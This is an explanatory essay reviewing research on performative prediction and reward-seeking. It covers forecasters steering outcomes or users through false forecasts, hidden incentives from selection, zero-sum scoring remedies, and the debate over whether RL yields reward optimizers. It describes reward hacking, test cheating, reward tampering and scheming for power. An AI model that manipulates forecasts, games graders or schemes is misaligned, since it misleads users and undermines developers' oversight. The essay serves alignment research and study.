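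Suppose the bank's forecaster sometimes publishes 60% and sometimes 100%. The bank fails 60% of the time after the lower forecast and 80% of the time after the higher one, so the lower forecast scores −0.24 on average and the higher one scores −0.20. Because −0.20 is the better score, training shifts the forecaster toward publishing 100%. This happens even if the training program includes no information about depositors reading the forecasts and the forecaster hasn't learned that they do.

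Treutlein and Hudson point out that learning a value for each possible forecast has the same result. A program could publish forecasts at random, keep a running average of the score each one received, and then always choose the forecast with the highest average. Its averages would converge to the expected scores in the original bank table, where 100% has the highest score. For the third bank, whose only self-consistent forecast is 50%, policy gradients push the forecast away from 50% in whichever direction it first leans.

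This takes many forecasts, because individual scores are noisy. The forecaster would have to publish each of the two forecasts about a hundred times, for similar banks with similar depositors, before the difference of 0.04 in average score was as large as its standard error. Rare events would seldom provide that much evidence, although a network trained on many kinds of event might pool evidence across them.

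Developers can also keep the influence part out of reinforcement learning. For example, they can publish one sampled forecast and reinforce another, sampled independently, a method Treutlein and Hudson connect to earlier work on "decoupled approval". If the forecaster publishes 60% and 100% equally often, the bank fails 70% of the time. Scored against those outcomes, a forecast of 60% averages −0.22 and one of 100% averages −0.30, so training favours 60%.

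Other researchers try to capture the influence part as fully as they can. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose behaviour changes their environment. They note that methods that aim for stability fall short of the best possible policy by a constant margin. Their own method estimates the full slope and, under certain conditions, provably reaches the best policy in a reasonable number of steps. That makes sense for an agent whose job is to change its surroundings, but the same method would teach the bank's forecaster to say 100%.

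### Choosing among trained forecasters

Even if no training step rewards a forecaster for influencing the event, developers can reintroduce that reward by choosing which trained forecasters to keep. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with small models in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn the rewarded behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience. They looked for changes to training that would reveal such an incentive.

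In one test, a model repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Predicting zero for both gave the lowest expected error in the current round. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removed all the randomness from the other in the next round, which made that round easier. Models trained by gradient descent alone almost never predicted more than 0.5.

Krueger and colleagues then kept the same measure of performance but added selection among learners, using an outer loop called population-based training. This method trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often made the prediction that simplified the next round.

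Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. A constant defector earns −0.5 a round and a constant cooperator earns 0. Policy-gradient training on the current round's reward alone almost always produced defectors, as intended, but population-based training often produced cooperators.

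An outer loop can reward results over a longer period than the inner training does. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round. But population-based training produced cooperators even with one-round intervals. Their explanation is that a learner cooperating now was probably also cooperating in the previous round, so it starts the current round in a better position and scores higher.

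The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues trained agents to estimate the value of each move from the current reward alone. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. It mostly tried cooperating after it had just cooperated, so it attributed the benefits of the previous move to the current one.

They also tried a remedy that rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner gets the benefit. This reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests to near its original level, except in some small populations with very short intervals. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service, where recommending an article could change readers' interests and drive some of them away. In that simulation, population-based training made predictions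 more accurate and changed the readership faster. Among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

Krueger and colleagues designed these environments to reward influence, and their models were tiny. The tests establish that selection can restore an incentive that the inner training lacks, but we can infer little from them about how strong the effect would be in a large language model.

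For forecasters, the outer loop could be a developer who publishes forecasts from two versions, each for different banks, and keeps the version with the better record. Even if both versions learned only from past events, one that exaggerates and forecasts 100% will on average have a better record than one that forecasts 60%. If the developer instead publishes only the 60% forecast and scores both versions on the same bank, the exaggerating version averages −0.40 and loses. So comparing forecasters on live outcomes doesn't always reward influence, but it does when each forecaster keeps the benefit of its own influence.

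### Scoring forecasters against each other

Even forecasters that maximize their own scores have less incentive to change an outcome when several of them forecast it together. Treutlein and Hudson model a simple prediction market in which the public forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts and each trader gets a Brier or similar score. The part of a trader's incentive that comes from influencing the outcome is proportional to the trader's weight. For the original bank, a single trader would forecast a 100% chance of failure. Ten equally weighted traders would each forecast about 61.1%, and the actual chance of failure would be about 60.6%.

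*Joint Scoring Rules*, by Hudson alone, goes further and rewards each forecaster with its own score minus the average score of its rivals. Suppose a forecaster competes against a copy of itself whose answers the training program holds fixed. Both get the same score whatever happens to the bank, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing the event, and the influence part vanishes. The accuracy part remains, because the forecaster would still beat the copy by moving closer to the true chance.

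Hudson's main theorem concerns a client who asks what would happen under each of several actions and then picks one. In the earlier example, the options have a 50% and a 25% chance of success, and a lone forecaster gains by reporting 20% for the better one. If there is also an honest rival, and the client believes the more favourable forecast for each option, the client still picks the better option and the dishonest forecaster scores 0.09 less than its rival. Hudson proves that with at least two forecasters who all know the true chances, the client picks the best action in every equilibrium. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to create such an incentive by accident.

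Hudson also ran an experiment with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated user with random preferences chose among the actions, favouring those whose predicted outcomes it liked better. Hudson trained models to predict the outcomes and deliberately ran the gradient through the user's decision, so each update accounted for how changing the forecast would change the user's choice. Because Hudson built this in, the experiment doesn't show whether models would discover this influence through ordinary training.

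With that gradient and no remedy, the models became more accurate about the action the user chose than models trained under either zero-sum method. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, at about the point when the user's utility stopped improving. The models were steering the user toward actions with predictable outcomes by giving false forecasts about the others. The problem reinforced itself because the worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more the model gained from keeping the user away from that action, and the less it gained from a correction that made the user more likely to choose it.

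Zero-sum scoring prevented this. Hudson tested it with a frozen copy of the model as the rival, and with two slightly different forecasts made by randomly switching off parts of the same network. In both versions, accuracy rose for the chosen action and across all actions, and the user's utility kept rising after it had levelled off for the models without zero-sum scoring.

In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer the user and compared ways to train them out of it. Removing the gradient through the user's decision, which is much like going back to training on past events, reduced the steering. Competition against a frozen copy reduced it at about the same rate. Competition between two slightly different forecasts reduced it faster and by more. Hudson suggests that when the forecasts differ, the more accurate one gains from having its action chosen,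 which helps training when it gets stuck. Taking away the reward for influence did not remove all the influence the models had learned.

### Influence without a built-in gradient

Few developers would deliberately run a gradient through their readers' decisions. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists four other routes by which a forecaster could come to use its influence:

- The model searches through possible forecasts, by design or because it learned to, and chooses one by its expected score.
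- Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as population-based training or economic competition.
- The model learns only from past events, and what it learned leads it to use its influence once it has some.
- Developers build powerful models by a process that does not use gradients at all.

Policy-gradient training on live outcomes also belongs in this group, because it rewards influence whether or not anyone intended it to. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues support the route through selection, at least in toy settings. The routes through search and generalization depend on what the forecaster has learned to do internally, which we can't determine from the slope of the expected score.

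The slope shows only which answers training makes more common. If a fixed habit of shading and a calculation about the grader both produce an answer of 100%, policy-gradient training on this bank reinforces them equally. Treutlein and Hudson similarly qualify their own results, saying that the model may pursue a different objective on new questions even if training sets the right incentives on every example.

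## Does being trained on a score make a system want the score?

In the well-known essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that an agent trained by reinforcement learning does not, by definition, want reward. Turner accepts that training could produce an agent that does, but thinks this is unlikely. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as teaching an agent to maximize reward, which makes it easy to conclude that the trained agent will want reward, and that a forecaster trained on a score will want a high score.

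### Reward as a training signal

Turner starts with someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby, that seeing friends will be fun, or that a hungry person should raise the slice to their mouth. None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the brain would have strengthened that thought too. Enough repetitions might produce someone who cares mainly about reward, but that is only one of many possible results.

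The same holds for policy-gradient training. When a forecaster samples a forecast p and receives a score S, the training program changes the network's parameters θ in proportion to

S × ∇ log π(p | question)

Here π(p | question) is the probability that the network answers p, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of change in θ that makes this answer more likely. Developers usually subtract a typical score from S to reduce noise. Suppose the typical score is −0.20 and the forecaster gives a bank an 80% chance of failing. If the bank fails, the score of −0.04 is 0.16 better than usual, so the program makes that answer more likely on similar questions. If the bank survives, the score of −0.64 is 0.44 worse, so the program makes the answer less likely. The score is a multiplier in the training program, and nothing in the formula gives the network a representation of the score or a desire to raise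 it.

Turner counts a system as a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task. He considers a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the robot's ways of recognizing and grabbing trash. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training never strengthened any interest in the button. Pressing it would also reinforce button-pressing, so the robot would end up collecting less trash.

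Turner argues that selecting for systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that try to maximize it, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximize their genetic fitness. Selection for reward also selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

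The theorems that guarantee reinforcement learning ends with a reward-maximizing agent require conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner notes that if the theorems applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would eventually cross the world to get it.

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as the widely used algorithm PPO. These methods adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without using a model of the environment to plan ahead. Turner also expects intelligent agents to care about reward somewhat, but not as their main motive.

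### What a score strengthens in a forecaster

Turner says only briefly that a similar lesson applies to the loss signals in supervised training. The argument looks stronger for a forecaster trained on recorded outcomes than it does for the robot. The training program adjusts the network using only the slope of the Brier score, 2(y − p), where y is the recorded outcome and p is the forecast. The network receives the question as input but never its own score. Adding ten points to every score would leave the slope unchanged, and would therefore produce the same trained forecaster.

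Suppose the network starts from the failure rate of similar banks. It also has a way to decide which banks are similar, a rough causal model in which falling bond prices weaken a bank, and a habit of discounting anonymous rumours. After a failure, the update strengthens whatever pushed the forecast up and weakens whatever pushed it down. A single outcome can strengthen a bad habit, but over thousands of questions training tends to favour the habits that usually bring forecasts closer to the outcomes. Training can also strengthen a habit of working out which answer would score best, but only if that habit improves the answers. On past events it adds little, because the forecast with the best expected score is the one that best describes the evidence about the bank.

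A developer might, however, show the forecaster its earlier scores. In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Wei Dai described how a system that sees its reward as an input might come to want it. A curious system notices that the number depends on its behaviour and considers whether raising it would be good. It may answer no, but a small change to its parameters that made it answer yes would increase its reward, so training pushes it that way. Quintin Pope replied that a policy-gradient method can't find that change if the system never tries answering yes, because there is no experience to reinforce. Matthew Gray thought the gradient would still favour any existing tendency to pursue reward, and that once the system first tried harder for reward, it would probably keep doing so. Turner responded that simpler habits learned earlier may already be earning the reward, which leaves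 little for training to improve.

Two conditions raised in this exchange help to make a system want its score: the system can observe or infer the score, and thinking about the score improves its answers. Supervised training on past events usually meets neither condition. The exchange doesn't establish how likely a system is to want its score.

### Where a proper score differs from other rewards

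Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more general objection in the same comments. If a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. The two policies differ even in ordinary training, because few rewards track the intended task perfectly. Gradient descent should therefore come to favour the first policy, even if the system never finds anything as unusual as a reward button.

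Turner replied that a lower loss may be a reason to expect a result, but it doesn't explain how training would produce that result. To solve mazes, a network has to distinguish walls from exits, but it doesn't have to represent the memory location that stores its reward.

Christiano's objection is weaker for forecasters trained on past events than for most other systems. A robot can fool its trainer by hiding trash under a rug, but a forecaster can't raise its expected score by misreporting what it believes about an event it cannot affect. Maximizing a proper score still differs slightly from doing the intended task, because developers sometimes record outcomes wrongly or write ambiguous questions. A forecaster that predicted how the developers would settle an ambiguous question would do a little better than one that considered only the event itself. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the comments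 that small differences can favour reasoning about reward if they are always present. Steven Byrnes answered that other pressures, such as training techniques that penalize complexity, could outweigh a small gain in reward.

This near-match also makes Turner's test harder to apply, because on most past events a forecaster can score well only by forecasting accurately. A tester would have to separate the two artificially, for example by telling the forecaster that a bank has failed but that the database used for grading wrongly lists it as having survived. Giving a probability of failure near 100% would then be accurate but score about −1, while giving one near 0% would be inaccurate but score about 0. Even then, a forecaster that answered 0% might have taken the question to be about the database.

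When forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast can differ from the honest one without anyone intervening, and Turner's argument offers less protection. Turner's robot may never go near its button during training, but a forecaster can sample 100%, and policy-gradient training on live outcomes then makes that answer more common, whether or not the forecaster represents its score.

The analogy has another weakness, which is that training could produce a forecaster that maximizes its score without wanting the score in Turner's sense. Turner expects trained systems to care about things that accompanied reward in the past, such as a clean room in the robot's case. For a forecaster, one such thing is a close match between its forecasts and what happens. A forecaster that cared about this match would have no interest in its grader, but it would still prefer to publish 100% for the bank,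 because that brings the forecast closer to the outcome on average. A forecaster that cared about describing the bank's prospects correctly would publish 60%. Training on past events rewards both forecasters equally, so it could produce the first.

### Systems that plan

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, objected that a model-free training method can produce a system that plans. Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps pulling the left one if someone swaps the levers. A recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next, learns to switch levers after perhaps five failures if it sees its past rewards and trains through many swaps. Once trained, it switches without any further change to its parameters. Training has produced a system that adapts its behaviour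 to get reward, even though the training algorithm contains no model of the levers.

This is a good objection to any claim that model-free training can't produce reward-seeking. But the recurrent network has its reward history as an input and trains in a world where the source of reward keeps changing. A forecaster that never learns how it scored has no such history. One that forecast a long series of questions, and saw its score on each before forecasting the next, might become a score-seeker by learning to work out what its current grader favoured, particularly if some graders used improper rules.

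Gwern and Turner also disagreed about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go. AlphaZero searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Turner argued that the network may have learned to value things that merely accompany winning, such as capturing pieces, so searching with its estimates doesn't make the whole system a reward optimizer. He would call the system a reward optimizer if most of its strength came from searching over the reward itself. Gwern replied that deeper search corrects the network's errors and approaches the true result of the game. Go programs that are ahead will give up territory to make victory safer, because their search counts only wins, not the margin of victory.

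In Go, the rules determine who has won at the end of every line of play, so a deep enough search reaches the real reward. A forecaster has no such rules for how depositors will behave. Still, a developer could write a program that generated twenty candidate forecasts, predicted the score of each, and published the best. If its predictions took the depositors' response into account, the program would choose 100% for the bank whenever that was among the candidates. Turner's argument doesn't cover such a program, because its developer built it to pursue a high score.

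### Developers who select for the score

Researchers often try to maximize reward, even though the systems they train may not. In the 2023 essay *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, Max H accepts a narrow form of Turner's claim, that running a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize its reward function. But Max H argues that researchers keep inventing and testing methods in search of ones that produce high reward efficiently and across many tasks. Max H guessed that Dreamer, a general and powerful reinforcement-learning method, would produce something closer to a reward maximizer in a simple maze than the basic method used in an earlier study. Daniel Filan similarly commented on Turner's essay that researchers would, if they could, replace a training algorithm that failed to maximize reward with one that did.

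Turner replied to Max H that this selection by researchers was probably too weak to produce systems that care about reward, but he didn't estimate how strong it would need to be. For forecasters, what the researchers measure matters as much as how strongly they select. Comparing methods on past events selects for skill, while comparing them on live events can also select for influence over those events. The same is true when developers choose among trained forecasters.

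Max H also imagines a human captive whom aliens train to predict text. Whenever the captive predicts a word wrongly, the aliens operate on the captive's brain to make the right answer more likely next time. One day an alien leaves the answer key in view. The captive starts copying from it, with an occasional deliberate mistake, and the aliens conclude that they have trained a superb predictor. Max H argues that the captive may pursue a high score to end the surgery, without valuing the score for its own sake.

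A forecaster could likewise seek a high score because it served some other purpose. However, the captive's plan depends on goals the captive had before training began. One commenter objected that an AI system has no such goals at the start, which makes the analogy less useful. Max H also doubted that any AI system of the time clearly had values.

### Did anyone believe the opposite?

Several researchers agreed with much of Turner's argument but thought few people held the view he was attacking. Richard Ngo suggested distinguishing what the training algorithm optimizes from what the trained policy optimizes, and predicted that most reinforcement-learning researchers would give sensible answers if asked about each separately. Evan Hubinger said a paper he had co-written three years earlier was already explicit that nobody knows how to make a system optimize a specified reward. Another commenter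 pointed to a 2019 report by K. Eric Drexler, which described reward as a signal that guides training rather than a source of value to the agent.

Turner cited textbooks and surveys as evidence of confusion, including one that describes the agent's job as maximizing long-run reinforcement. Filan defended such statements as correct descriptions of what the algorithm is for. Turner replied that researchers kept making the mistake in conversation, including a senior one who acknowledged it. Rohin Shah also said he often had to explain the point. Turner later described a workshop talk in which Yoshua Bengio seemed to argue that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers by default. One reader thought the two were discussing different things, Bengio the training process and Turner the trained system.

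The exchange shows how easily people can misread the wording, though the number of people confused has no bearing on whether forecasters will seek their scores. Olli Järviniemi praised *Reward is not the optimization target* in a review, retracted the review, and then restored it with a clarification. Järviniemi still agreed that reward-seeking isn't true by definition, but thought various forms of it were very likely, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, cheating on software tests. Turner does not count that behaviour as optimizing reward.

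### Gaming the specification or optimizing the signal

By December 2025, many people had asked whether cheating by language models had refuted Turner's original argument. In an essay dated 19 December, Turner answered that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a system finds a solution its designers did not intend, for example by writing the expected test results directly into a program instead of making the program work. In reward optimization, the system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the code that computes it. Turner classed nearly everything observed so far as specification gaming, and cited as support an Anthropic experiment in which models very rarely altered their own reward function.

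A forecaster games the specification if it searches the web and finds an article reporting the outcome it was supposed to predict, and tampers with its reward if it edits the database of outcomes. The forecaster that publishes 100% for the bank leaves the scoring process alone, so its behaviour is specification gaming, though its motive could still be the score. Turner acknowledges that reward optimization includes choosing actions because they maximize reward, even without tampering, and that nobody can reliably test for this, since different motives can produce the same behaviour. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle what its motive is either. A model that mentions getting a high reward might be speaking loosely about doing well, repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward in itself.

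Turner also withdrew one of the original arguments, because a language model learns about reward from text before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner had argued in 2022 that reward-seeking would need to take hold early in reinforcement learning to become a system's main goal, and that a system could hardly seek reward before it knew what reward was. People, for example, come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward circuits.

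The withdrawn argument still seems sound for a weather model trained from scratch on temperatures and pressures, which never encounters the idea of a score. But a language model may have read about Brier scores and forecasting tournaments, so from its first training question it could consider what would score well. If doing so led to better-scoring answers, policy-gradient training could reinforce it.

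Turner gave three reasons for now considering reward optimization more likely than in 2022:

- Models read many stories in which clever AI systems pursue reward. A model that comes to see itself as a clever AI system may act out the stereotype.
- Training a language model to have particular priorities looks easier than Turner once thought, so developers could probably make one prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.
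- Since models already know the concept of reward, reinforcement learning can strengthen any tendency they have to seek it.

The second reason matters for how developers write their prompts. Turner suggests deliberately making a reward optimizer by telling a model to maximize its numerical reward while it generates answers, then training it on those answers, possibly with the instruction removed. A developer who tells a forecaster before every training question to get the best possible Brier score is doing something similar, though when the questions are about past events, the instruction amounts to asking for accuracy.

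Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and turned this into two forecasts with explicit criteria. The first would fail if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication described a system trained by reinforcement learning that met all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it prefers more reward without completing the task to completing the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
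- The behaviour arose from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

The second forecast, about the cause, would fail only if the first also failed and there was evidence that the model wasn't simply copying stories about AI. That evidence could come from replicating the behaviour in a model that had read nothing about AI, showing that the behaviour persists once stereotypes about misbehaving AI are removed, or credibly tracing it to reinforcement learning alone.

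These criteria help settle the dispute about tampering, but they omit much of what matters for forecasters. One reader of the 2025 essay suggested asking where a system intervenes on the causal chain leading to the reward. For the bank, the chain runs from the forecast to the depositors, then to the bank's fate, the recorded outcome and finally the score. A forecaster could intervene near the start by causing the bank to fail, or near the end by editing the record. Turner's third condition would exclude a forecaster that causes the failure, however often it chose a higher score over an honest forecast. The same forecaster would count as a reward optimizer under the 2022 test, which has no such condition, if it made that choice reliably.

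## When does training favour thinking about the score over skill at the task?

Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which leaves open which computations those will be. A language model can answer a question about a bank by thinking about the bank or by thinking about what its grader will count as a good answer. When both approaches earn good scores, training strengthens both. Which one prevails then depends on how often the model used each at the start, how well each scores, how quickly each improves and how far each carries over to other tasks.

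### Motives that fit the same rewards

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, treats a trained system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the system does. Reinforcement gives a pattern more influence if the behaviour it causes earns high reward. The outcome also depends on "implicit priors", meaning everything else that makes some patterns more likely than others, such as the text a model learned from before reinforcement began. These priors matter because training never finds the best possible behaviour. Many current models probably finish training without cheating in ways that would have increased their reward, because they never tried it.

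The essay's main example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for getting high ratings from a second model. Three kinds of motive would earn it the maximum reward. A fitness-seeker wants its own patterns to keep their influence after training, or wants something that leads directly to this, such as reward, so a reward-seeker is one kind of fitness-seeker. A schemer wants something that continued influence would help it obtain, such as long-term power, and earns reward as a means to that. The third possibility is a patchwork of narrow motives, perhaps one for passing tests and another for getting high ratings, which together produce the best-scoring behaviour. The motive the developers intended, such as following instructions, earns slightly less reward than all three whenever the grader makes mistakes.

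An agent can do well in training even if its goal plays no role in training. One that cared only about the reward figure in a log file would score well as long as passing the tests was the easiest way to raise that figure.

Ordinary training results can't distinguish these motives, but developers can try what the essay calls an honest test, in which they credibly offer high reward for bad behaviour. A reward-seeker should accept, but a fitness-seeker that wants lasting influence should refuse, because the developers would train the tendency away if it accepted. For a forecaster, the offer might be full marks for saying that a bank has a 0% chance of failure when it has already closed.

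Models sometimes think about how training will change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that occasionally reasoned, without prompting, that a misaligned action might be reinforced and become more likely later. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared. It was reasoning about what training would select, but this falls short of wanting to be selected as an end in itself.

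Because training constrains motives less than actions, developers may have some room to influence a model's motives. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a model might keep good aims even in an environment that rewards harmful or greedy behaviour. Timing also matters if a system keeps learning after release. When a reader raised this case in the comments on the behavioral selection essay, the reply was that selection never stops, so one must say at which moment one wants to predict the system's motives. This applies to a forecaster that developers keep updating on live outcomes.

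### A toy model of two ways to answer

*Physics of RL*, an essay about when reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking, turns part of this argument into mathematics. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about the reward and those that don't. Let p be the share of attempts that reason about the reward, s the average reward they earn, and l the average reward of the others. The essay calls l the "local skill", since it consists of know-how that may work on only one task. Average reward is then

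R = ps + (1 − p)l

The difference s − l is the skill gap. If it is positive, thinking about reward currently pays.

Training changes all three quantities at once. A reconstruction from the essay's verbal description uses log-odds, such as ln[p/(1 − p)] for the share, which keep each quantity between 0 and 1. The log-odds then change at these rates:

- share of reward-seeking: p(1 − p)(s − l)
- reward-seeking skill: a·p·s(1 − s)
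- local skill: b·(1 − p)·l(1 − l)

The constants a and b, which the essay calls learnabilities, set how quickly practice improves each skill. Each skill also improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. A model that almost never thinks about reward therefore gets little practice at it, while its local skill improves steadily.

When a model rarely thinks about reward, training seldom has an example of reward-seeking to reinforce, even if reward-seeking has a large advantage. For example, suppose a model thinks about reward in 1% of its attempts, those attempts earn 0.8 on average and the rest earn 0.5, and both learnabilities are 0.1. After about 67 units of training, the local skill has caught up at 0.8, while the share of attempts that involve thinking about reward has risen to only 1.1%. From then on, those attempts earn less than the rest, and their share falls.

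Training on a single task can favour reward-seeking over skill at that task in two ways. Reward-seeking may start with an advantage that the skill is slow to erase, or the two may start level and reward-seeking may improve much faster. One commenter on the essay found the second plausible because a model that thinks explicitly about reward may explore better strategies, but found the opposite quite plausible too, because a narrower motive may focus the model on the strategies that work best for its own task.

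### Why more varied tasks can tip the balance

Suppose the model trains on N similar tasks at once, and practice on one carries over to the others. Let c be the strength of that transfer, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In the simplest version of the mathematical model, transfer multiplies each quantity's rate of change by 1 + (N − 1)c, where c can differ between the habit of thinking about reward, the skill of doing so, and the local skill.

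A second run has 100 tasks and the same starting values as the single-task run. The habit and the reward-seeking skill each transfer between tasks with strength 0.5, and the local skill does not transfer. The habit and the reward-seeking skill now change 50.5 times as fast as in the single-task run, while the local skill changes no faster.

| Training | Share of reward-seeking | Reward-seeking skill | Local skill |
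|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One task, 67 units | 1.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One task, 750 units | 0.5% | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 100 tasks, 7.5 units each | 50% | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 100 tasks, 10 units each | 97% | 0.94 | 0.55 |

The third and fourth rows use the same total amount of training. Training on one task makes the model excellent at that task and halves the share of reward-seeking. When the training is spread over a hundred tasks, reward-seeking becomes as common as everything else combined, because every task strengthens the same habit while the model has to learn the local skills from scratch for each task. By 10 units per task, the share of reward-seeking has reached 97% and the model has largely stopped practising the local skills.

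Adding tasks favours reward-seeking only if the habit of thinking about reward transfers between tasks better than local skill does. If local skill also transferred with strength 0.5, all three quantities would change 50.5 times as fast in the hundred-task run as in the single-task run, and reward-seeking would lose again. If local skill transferred better, adding tasks would work against reward-seeking.

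The starting share of reward-seeking matters almost as much. While reward-seeking is rare, its share grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of that share, so if it starts out ten times rarer, it takes about ten times as long to become common. In the example, roughly ten times as many tasks would offset this. *Physics of RL* reports the same pattern, with the number of tasks needed for reward-seeking to win forming nearly a straight line when plotted against its starting probability on logarithmic scales. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* similarly describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's state before reinforcement strongly affects what reinforcement produces.

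Some evidence suggests that real models stay close to where they start. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked internal features of language models through training and found small, gradual changes, concentrated in formatting features in the later layers. Directly adjusting those features recovered about 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, which suggests that it mainly draws out what a model already has. Other researchers have found that long training can extend what a model can work out, so this may not hold for the largest runs.

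The behavioral selection essay also argues, without equations, that variety in training tasks favours reward-seeking. Whenever a system has no habit suited to a new task but can tell what would earn reward, training strengthens its general motive to seek reward. The essay compares this to the way language models learn general patterns in text because memorizing each passage separately is less useful. But it notes that developers may use only a handful of kinds of reward, in which case a handful of narrow motives would be enough to score well on all of them.

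### Assumptions and objections

*Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions strong and unrealistic. Its model classifies every attempt as either task-focused or reward-seeking, although a real attempt can mix thoughts about both. It represents reward-seeking by a single number and assumes that transfers from different tasks simply add up. It also assumes that getting better at the task doesn't help a reward-seeker. That can hardly be right for a forecaster, since someone who knows nothing about banks gains little from knowing how forecasts about them are graded. Letting reward-seekers benefit from skill at the task would make it easier for them to win, because their disadvantage would shrink as the AI being trained became more skilled.

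A more elaborate simulation in the essay represents tasks as points in space, with stronger transfer between nearby ones, and draws the starting skills and learnabilities at random. Increasing the number of tasks again favoured reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skill. Those conditions are themselves in dispute, so the simulation mainly shows that the result holds with some irregularity between tasks.

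One commenter wanted the model to account for the effort of learning each skill. If thinking about reward replaces a thousand separate skills, it could save a lot of effort, and training could favour it from almost any starting point. If it works only alongside those skills, it is one more thing to learn, and training should go on improving the separate skills instead. The same commenter pointed out that other abilities generalize too. Arithmetic, for example, helps with many tasks and has nothing to do with a grader. This seems to me the most damaging objection to any simple argument that varied training favours reward-seeking, because varied training also rewards broad competence.

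 Any argument from variety to reward-seeking has to explain why thinking about the grader would carry over better than good reasoning does.

In another exchange, the author said the model is meant to distinguish taking actions that lead to high reward from thinking about the grading process in order to earn that reward, and added that a reward-seeker in this sense may behave perfectly well. A commenter objected that this conflated whether a system plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as part of the world it can act on.

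The essay proposes testing the model on small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap, the starting share and the transfer. The starting share is probably the easiest to control. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trained models to produce a particular quotation in 20% of their training samples before reinforcement began, to study how the initial probability of a behaviour affects later learning. Setting the starting share of reasoning about a grader would be harder, since someone has to decide which answers count as such reasoning.

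### Traits that spread without being rewarded

A habit can also spread because it tends to appear in answers that score well for other reasons. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which the biologist George Price published in 1970 to explain how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. If a given answer either has the trait or lacks it, whatever the state of training, the equation reduces to

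change in average trait = Cov(ω, trait)

Here ω is the probability of an answer after a training step divided by its probability before, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose 10% of a model's answers mention the grader, and one step makes each of those answers 20% more likely. The covariance is 0.1 × (1.2 − 1) = 0.02, so their share rises from 10% to 12%. The increase is the same whether those answers scored well because they mentioned the grader or because careful answers happened to mention it more often.

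Soubki and colleagues first checked this in a small simulation where reward depended only on a hidden quality of each answer. A trait that was more common among high-quality answers spread, and one that was more common among poor answers declined, although neither trait affected the reward.

They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint in each question suggesting one of four answers. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or there were no hints in training, changing a wrong hint had almost no effect on the trained models' answers. The estimates from the Price equation came within 0.033 of the measured changes.

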